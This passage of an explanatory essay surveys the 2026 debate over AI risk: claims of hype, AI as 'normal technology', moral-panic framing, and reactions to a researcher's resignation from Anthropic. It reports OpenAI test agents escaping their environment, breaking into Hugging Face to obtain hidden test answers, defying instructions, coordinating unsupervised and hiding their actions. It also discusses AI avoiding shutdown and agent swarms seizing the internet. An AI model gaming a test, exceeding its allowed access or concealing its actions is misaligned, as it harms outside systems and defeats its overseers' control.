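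Seymour's comments show how easily the charges can be confused. In a post on X quoted by Phillips, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that the industry had used for over a decade "as a PR game". In his essay, however, he says he does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon up, sincerely believe what they say. The two statements are consistent only if "sales pitch" describes the effect of a warning and not the reason for it. Seymour writes that for worried people who keep building AI, "The risk is the justification", because they believe that reckless people will build it if conscientious people don't. That criticism of their reasoning can hold even if nobody is lying. Judging what companies intend requires other evidence, such as how they behave when a warning costs them money.

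### Are the capabilities inflated?

According to a summary in the Italian weekly Internazionale, Seymour's essay presented OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as another case of hype crediting AI with far more than it had shown. He objected that OpenAI had built on the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that nobody had peer-reviewed the result, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considered the problem unsolved.

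Two of those objections fail. Reviewers look for mistakes in a proof, and a computer has checked every step of this one. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published and at least two more years have passed, so its official position could not have changed within days. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Scientific American also judged the problem solved as written, though it noted that many experts had imagined a version without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof in November covered that version.

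Seymour's objection about credit is more serious. Buckmaster had spent months on the problem, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes a bitter dispute over how OpenAI reached its proof. Both teams also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had devised. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had used several AI models themselves, including OpenAI's, so even if they deserve all the credit, the episode still shows AI helping to solve a problem that had been open for generations.

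AI's mathematical results in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it is elaborate autocomplete. Nobody had published a proof of the Navier–Stokes blow-up for a model to repeat. Bender could answer that the model recombined existing ideas without understanding them, and the proof does not rule that out. But "stochastic parrot" was useful mostly because people took it to mean that AI would fail at anything requiring thought. Her answer doesn't defend that prediction, which matters more to someone whose job or computer network is at stake than whether AI understands what it does.

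In 2025 the AI Now Institute backed its criticism with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That view may still be correct, but it concerned the methods of the time, and companies were free to look for better ones. The institute also complained that tests with names like "Humanity's Last Exam" measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. This was a fair criticism of exams, but it has less force against an open problem, which has no answer key.

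Seymour's point about goals needs a different test, because even brilliance at mathematics would not refute it. A chess program wants nothing, yet it protects its queen because losing the queen tends to lose the game. Nobody has to program that habit separately, and it affects the game even if an opponent calls it a mere description. An AI that chooses actions by their likely results could avoid being switched off in the same way, with no inner life. Finding out whether real systems do this requires observing them.

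OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, which is some evidence that the agents can behave in ways nobody asked for. Seymour argued that OpenAI had given the models tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so the programs did what their makers had set them up to do. Phillips reports that the agents went onto the internet against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done. Both accounts can be accurate, because OpenAI made the attack possible without ordering it. The attack seems to have been a small-scale loss of control rather than a "rebellion".

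The general charge that AI cannot do what its makers say has become harder to defend, but that doesn't make every claim by an AI company true. A theorem doesn't show whether a chatbot is safe to use in a hospital. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in medicine and war before it was ready, and has made people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its errors. The charge of exaggeration may be true of one product and not another, so critics have to make it case by case. No mathematical result can show that a future system would escape control and kill people.

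### What survives if the capabilities are real

Vinsel defines criti-hype as criticism that feeds on hype, so the term does not apply to a critic who repeats an accurate claim about AI's power. The other three charges do not depend on this definition.

It is still true that AI companies profit from the claim, and they stand to make more money the more powerful their product is. That is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Regulators require trials because drug companies have a financial interest in their medicines, but some of those medicines work. Phillips makes a similar argument with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf eventually comes. He adds that many people who call for precautions have no product to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks.

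Present harms also remain, though some change. Seymour says employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even when machines can't yet do the work. If the machines can do it, employers can carry out the threat, and workers are worse off. His other examples include the water and energy that data centres consume and the use of poorly protected systems for fraud and sabotage. These are problems however capable the systems are, and more capable systems would make the sabotage worse.

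Hagen Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of AI, think their allies spend too much effort on exposing hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they mention people whose visas were revoked because an AI tool flagged something they said. Proving that the tool is overrated would not restore those visas.

It is less certain that talk of catastrophe makes these harms harder to deal with. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who argues that if governments build rules around "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies". Surveys and experiments can test this prediction about how attention works. The prediction is also harder to defend if that future is not a fantasy.

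Of the critics' complaints, the one about excluded experts is strengthened most if AI's capabilities are real. Bender told Prospect that she was troubled by "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where people from the industry are met with awe and critics are put in a "sceptics box". The AI Now Institute wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents in whether schools use facial recognition on their children. It also gives an example of outside experts catching errors. In 2023 researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work. A more capable AI would produce more such claims, in more fields, and experts in those fields would have to check each one. But knowing nursing or chemistry does not qualify a person to judge how fast AI will improve,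 so listening to these experts would not settle the argument about superintelligence.

Some writers on the left no longer call the claims about AI inflated but keep their other criticisms. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology, and cites Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee and so hardly a neutral source. But the socialist magazine Jacobin published Phillips's reply to such arguments in the same month as Seymour's essay, along with Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. A critic can share this concern about power without believing the companies' forecasts. The AI Now Institute doubts that AGI is near, but expects that achieving it would further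 concentrate power in the few companies that control the computers and data.

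## AI as a normal technology, and alarm as a harmful panic

People can accept that AI's abilities are real and still reject the warnings about it. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Other opponents of alarm care less about the pace and think the warnings themselves do harm by delaying a useful technology and frightening the public.

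### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor were known for debunking AI products in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The title misleads many people, because the essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They chose the word to oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they see in both hopeful and fearful accounts.

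Narayanan went further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, where he compared the scale of AI's effects with that of the industrial revolution. Effects that large would make it transformative AI by the usual definition. He and Kapoor disagree with Dario Amodei mainly about the danger of AI and the speed of its effects, which they expect to take decades.

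In a 2026 interview for the online magazine Persuasion, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity still sounded "pretty abnormal". Narayanan replied that the timescale determines what governments can do. If AI transformed work within a year or two, retraining people would take too long, and governments could only prepare for mass joblessness. If the change took decades, ordinary policies would have time to work.

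### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate them with software:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests, or benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
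| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliable results, and the work of fitting a model to a real task |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | The time people need to learn new tools |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

New models come out every few months, but Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He cites factories, which took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because progress comes from a feedback loop between research and everyday use. Developers of driverless cars needed experience on real roads to improve them, but had to expand their trials gradually because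 mistakes could kill people, and the process took two decades.

Software engineering is a useful test because AI has spread faster there than almost anywhere else. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI already writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. He explains this by comparing their work to a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver it, which includes checking it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for its failures. Each layer takes roughly a third of the time, and AI has sped up only the coding. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the job would still take two-thirds as long as before, so an engineer could finish at most one and a half times as much work. That limit holds only while people have to do the other two parts. Mounk asked why AI would not take those over too within three to ten years.

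Part of Narayanan's answer is that AI is unreliable. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, and a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, and someone would have to check all its work. According to his keynote, none of the benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

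### How fast is AI spreading now?

The two sides disagree even about the present. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls the speed of adoption unprecedented. It states that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people can have access to a tool without changing how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI gave it "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. An earlier survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

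All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, and they measure different things. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, while their opponents cite one in which 76% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the pace of adoption depends on the field. Coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years, whereas a medical system that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely.

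Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he called the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". He thinks hype gets people to try a tool, but they keep using it only if it helps them. Evidence from medicine also supports this view. Writing in Prospect in 2025, Ethan Zuckerman noted that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists.

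### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

The main reply was *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years approving a program that predicts blood poisoning while its doctors type their cases into ChatGPT without asking anyone. AI that understands ordinary language fits into an office much as a new assistant would, so it needs less reorganisation than the electric motor did.

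The reply also argues that AI could transform the world before most businesses have adopted it. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has few regulators to satisfy and can use each new model to help build the next. If this produced a superintelligence, it could help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar argument, that future systems could learn on the job and solve problems with their own deployment, but calls the current evidence mixed.

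Whether AI could shorten these delays depends on what causes them. Some come from a shortage of skilled work, such as connecting a model to a company's old databases, and better AI could do more of that work. Others come from physical processes. Narayanan's example is a clinical trial, which may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Laws and liability rules also cause delays, because people have to agree to change them. The argument that AI could speed things up is therefore stronger for software, AI research and cyberattacks than for medicine, where Amodei himself allows for delays.

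Even the physical limits may be less strict than they seem. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so driverless cars may have taken decades only because today's AI needs so much data. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need fewer miles on the road.

In his keynote, Narayanan took the prospect of AI improving itself seriously, but said it could mean very different things. A program might try thousands of small changes to a model and keep the ones that worked, which he called a familiar kind of glorified trial and error. Or AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas feed into it. He expected AI to speed up the parts of research that a computer can check, and to struggle with the rest.

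He and his colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, so the answer was not online, and asked the paper's authors to grade the agents' work. The title of the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gives their conclusion as of August 2026. That conclusion rests on only two papers and predates the autumn's mathematical proofs, which weaken Narayanan's remark in July that AI seemed nowhere near the surprising connections behind great discoveries. But the proofs don't refute his forecast about research that is harder to check.

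Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is conditional. In a note to their 2025 guide, they wrote that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement with three people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which the statement defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* group thought it would probably arrive within that decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the world.

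### Control without a halt

A slow transformation could still end badly, so Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI. Many researchers hope to make AI safe through alignment, which means training it to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can also limit what an AI can do, whatever its goals, for example by not letting it control a power station. In the joint statement, both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that today's AI should not control critical systems. The *AI 2027* group expects such limits to fail once AI is much more capable than the people enforcing them.

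Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get so far ahead of people. Some tasks, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can overcome. In most others, Narayanan argues, what people can do depends more on their learning and tools than on their biology, and AI is one of those tools. He compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine far stronger than any person. But a crane operator chooses what to lift, and people who fear a loss of control expect AI to make more and more of the choices. In response, Narayanan wants laws to prevent a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people, which he regards as a catastrophe even if the AI is well behaved.

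He and Kapoor also hold that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computers fits this principle poorly, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. They could answer that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a form of deployment, and that better security would have stopped the attack.

Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into the thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's effects on jobs looked normal so far. But he thought its dangers did not, and that they could justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They conceded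 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt, so safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

They propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals and schools, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Restricting the models themselves, they argue, would gain only a few months, because rivals soon match the best models. A longer delay would require governments to license models and limit what researchers may publish. They note that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

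A few months may still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and the essay accepts that tests before release could give them that time. It also admits that the American government has done little to build resilience, so the argument against stronger restrictions relies on defences that mostly don't exist yet.

Some critics of the industry think calling AI "normal" concedes too much. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) that the word makes AI sound like the next step in inevitable progress, which people can adapt to but not refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology sets its own course, but they do say AI is not going away, and their advice is mostly about adapting to it.

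### What alarm might cost

Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of extinction is worth researching, but that estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is less patient with such worries, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that it was "a form of murder" to let people die whom AI could have saved if its development had not been prevented.

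A calmer version appeared in Persuasion in July 2026, in an essay answering the campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The essay grants that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus. But it argues that the same AI might help to develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even one that worked against all such viruses, and that a ban could prevent both. It makes the same point about asteroids, climate change and famine, and suggests that replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" makes the sentence much more plausible. It still favours government standards and independent testing of the most powerful systems.

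The loss from delay could be very large. Suppose AI would eventually save ten million lives a year through better medicine. A year's delay would then mean ten million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a delay that cut the chance of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point would save the same number on average. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of the danger might think a well-used year could easily achieve that, while someone who thinks the danger is science fiction would see only the ten million deaths. Judging whether to delay therefore requires some view of how likely disaster is and whether waiting would make it less likely.

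The Persuasion essay considers the danger a fantasy. One of its reasons is that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so it makes little sense to say that machines will exceed ours. The AI Futures Project had already answered a similar argument by applying it to size. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The essay also argues that almost every real process eventually stops improving. That is probably true, but AI could far exceed human ability before it does.

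The harm a restriction does also depends on what it covers. A treaty against superintelligence could exempt a specialised program such as AlphaFold, but it would be harder to spare medical research if the best tool for it turned out to be the general system that campaigners want to stop.

Another complaint is that frightened governments write rules that suit the largest companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen used the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal drink. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and companies that wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation and said the resulting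 state laws were hurting start-ups.

Luccioni and LaCroix, who distrust the industry, share investors' worry that licences and costly safety procedures could shut out small developers and people who share their models freely. A million-dollar safety review would be negligible for a company spending billions, but it could ruin a firm of ten people. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that the effect depends on how the rules are designed. A law that applied only to the most expensive models would burden large companies but not small ones.

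Andreessen also argued that the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI while the West held back. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly warns the United States against developing its defences more slowly while its adversaries develop means of attack faster. Opponents of alarm contradict one another on this point. A delay of a few months would be disastrous only if AI were about to give its owner decisive power, which is close to what the alarmed believe. Narayanan rejects that premise. He argues that no single breakthrough will deliver the economic rewards, because they go to whichever country puts AI to good use over decades.

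Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He said these stories discouraged the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. The Persuasion essay adds that a terrifying fantasy may drown out the sober discussion that AI needs. Huang and Andreessen both profit when AI grows quickly, so their claims need the same checking as Anthropic's warnings.

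Hostility to AI has occasionally led to property damage. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Bengio's institute, Mila. Warnings of extinction shouldn't be blamed for all of this. The graffiti at Mila read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS", and many people oppose data centres because of the water and electricity they use.

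### When alarm is a moral panic

Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic, a sociological term that Stanley Cohen made famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of Britain's reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts. As Luccioni and LaCroix summarise his model, a fairly minor incident attracts exaggerated news coverage. Politicians and other public figures, whom Cohen called "moral entrepreneurs", condemn a group as a threat to society's values, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities then introduce punishments or surveillance that often outlast the panic. The condemned group becomes a "folk devil", and people pay less attention to the deeper problems that made them anxious.

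Concern is only one of the five signs of a moral panic that the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed in 1994. The others are hostility towards some group, wide agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and sudden rises and falls in attention. AI alarm does come in waves. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha counts at least one a year since the pause letter of 2023, and writes of a "panic over rogue synthetic minds". But that September's wave followed a real security incident as well as a researcher's resignation, and attention can also rise repeatedly because things keep going wrong. Wide agreement is missing, since experts, companies and politicians disagree about how serious the threat is.

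Disproportion is the hardest sign of a panic to establish because it requires an independent measure of the harm. Cohen could compare the headlines with the actual damage at the seaside. Researchers can do something similar for fears about AI's present effects, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite evidence that early fears about AI companions were often exaggerated. But researchers can't measure the damage from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A critic has to show that the danger of extinction is small before calling the fear of it a panic, and can't use the label as evidence. The mods and rockers did fight, so even a proven panic can concern a real problem.

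Luccioni and LaCroix argue that alarm about AI is an unusual moral panic. In Cohen's model, outsiders condemn a group with little power, the "folk devil". With AI, they say, the main people spreading the alarm are the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of the companies that build it, and the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product. They think this "inversion" helps the companies by advertising their product and distracting from pollution, low pay and the use of other people's work without permission.

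The differences they describe could equally mean that the model doesn't fit. Calling the dangerous machine imaginary also assumes the answer to the main question, since the alarmed believe that companies are trying to build it. The industry is also divided. Yudkowsky and Bengio don't run companies that sell AI, while Huang and Andreessen, who are as much a part of the industry's elite as Amodei, want the alarm to stop.

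## How one warning was received in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven short posts, he said he thought the AI industry was putting everyone's lives at risk. Within three weeks, the heads of rival companies had called for slower development, the American and Chinese governments had rejected the idea, and six company leaders had signed an accord at the White House. People holding each of the four views of AI joined the argument, often using the same few facts.

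### The breach at Hugging Face

Many of those facts came from an incident in July. OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the models found an unexpected way out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test.

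*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI released in late August. The agents had turned an internal software system into a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, then told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the number of agents at 700.

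The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and it found no sign that they had altered its public models.

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue", though they differed more over what the term meant than over what had happened. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that they had not, because OpenAI gave them a task and they cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the term was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

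Others focused on OpenAI's precautions. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. His criticism fits the view of AI as a normal technology, because it treats the breach as a security failure that better engineering could prevent. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, also faulted the isolation, but he expected people to look back on the breach as a turning point because models had become capable enough for a failed test to harm real systems.

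### Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected superhuman systems soon that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

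The posts combined claims about scale, speed and danger. Coxon went further than Amodei on speed, since Amodei allows years for clinical trials. Coxon gave no probability for the danger, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to a near certainty. His most distinctive claim was about what his colleagues believed, which only they could confirm or deny.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, confirmed it the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger's own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, since "the next decade" runs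 to 2036 and "the end of the decade" is about 2030. It is also one person's judgement, although few people are better placed to know how the safety work is going.

Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He said Coxon had been criticising the pace of the whole industry, not Anthropic. That is a generous reading of a thread that includes the line "Neither company is acting responsibly", but Coxon's interview with Axios gives it some support. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors and was more worried about what would happen as the pressure to win increased, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

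On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
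3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. His main fear was that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

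Amodei and Coxon still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wanted companies to keep training new models, and told CNN that going too slowly would leave the technology with "the wrong people".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Support for a slowdown predated Coxon's intervention four days earlier. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and that Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including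 Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace.

### Replies from Trump, China and Nvidia

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also said that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. On 29 September he promised never to stifle "a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He and Coxon therefore agree that AI is enormously consequential, but disagree about whether the greater danger is building it too fast or losing the race.

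China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. But Trump thought slowing down would lose the United States its lead. Which of them is right depends on whether a slowdown bound only American companies, which would help China catch up, or bound everybody equally, which could keep the United States in front. The two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he wanted little cooperation beyond that.

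Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned Coxon's claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also played down fears of runaway AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Other AI enthusiasts suspected a coordinated plot to win regulations favouring the biggest companies. Some commentators saw Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

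### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the six as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company undertook to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
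- keep an internal team to make sure those controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor assess them;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

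Of the four measures, the outside auditor is closest to what Amodei had asked for, but none of them limits the pace of development. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Like the extinction statement of 2023, the accord was short and general enough for people who disagreed about the danger to sign it together. After the meeting, Amodei repeated Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins, then said the technology had "very real risks".

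Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. He gave the order while launching a government chatbot that may soon help Americans apply for a first passport. Federal documents will now use the same term for that chatbot and for the machine Coxon fears, which makes it harder to discuss either clearly.

### Why this warning spread

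According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the post in which the safety researcher Jan Leike announced his resignation from OpenAI. X can count the same person more than once, so Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) went too far in describing an earlier count of views as 100 million people.

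Hindustan Times offers the most common explanation, that Coxon "lit a match" to a pile of worrying incidents. Leike, who resigned in 2024, had no comparable breach to point to. But this better explains why a warning could spread in 2026 than why this one did. The Hugging Face breach had already been public for seven weeks, and Altman's remarks in late July, when the breach was still fresh news, drew much less attention.

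Critics emphasise the help Coxon received. He says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety. They quickly promoted his posts, as did researchers at non-profits, some of whose donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes AI risk seriously. Their support surely helped, but many of the same people had been publicising warnings for years, so it can't by itself explain why this one drew a much larger response. It also has no bearing on whether Coxon is right.

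Coxon may have been an unusually persuasive messenger. He was unknown, he had worked on making models more capable rather than on safety, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". He also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier with similar fears, but he published his full explanation only on 11 September, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Coxon's thread was already famous by then, so comparing the two cannot show how much the messenger mattered.

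The replies from inside Anthropic probably did most to keep the story going. Companies usually dispute what a departing critic says, which leaves reporters with one person's word against another's. But a senior colleague agreed with Coxon within a day, and the chief executive largely agreed within a week. Their agreement removed the easiest reason to ignore Coxon, though it can't explain the attention the warning got in the first few hours, before anyone had replied.

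Timing mattered too. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on the same day as Coxon's thread, which made talk of superhuman machines sound less far-fetched. Congressional elections were due on 3 November, and local anger about data centres had already made AI a political problem, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) points out. Luck may also have played a part. Because all these causes were present at once, it is impossible to tell from a single case how much each contributed.

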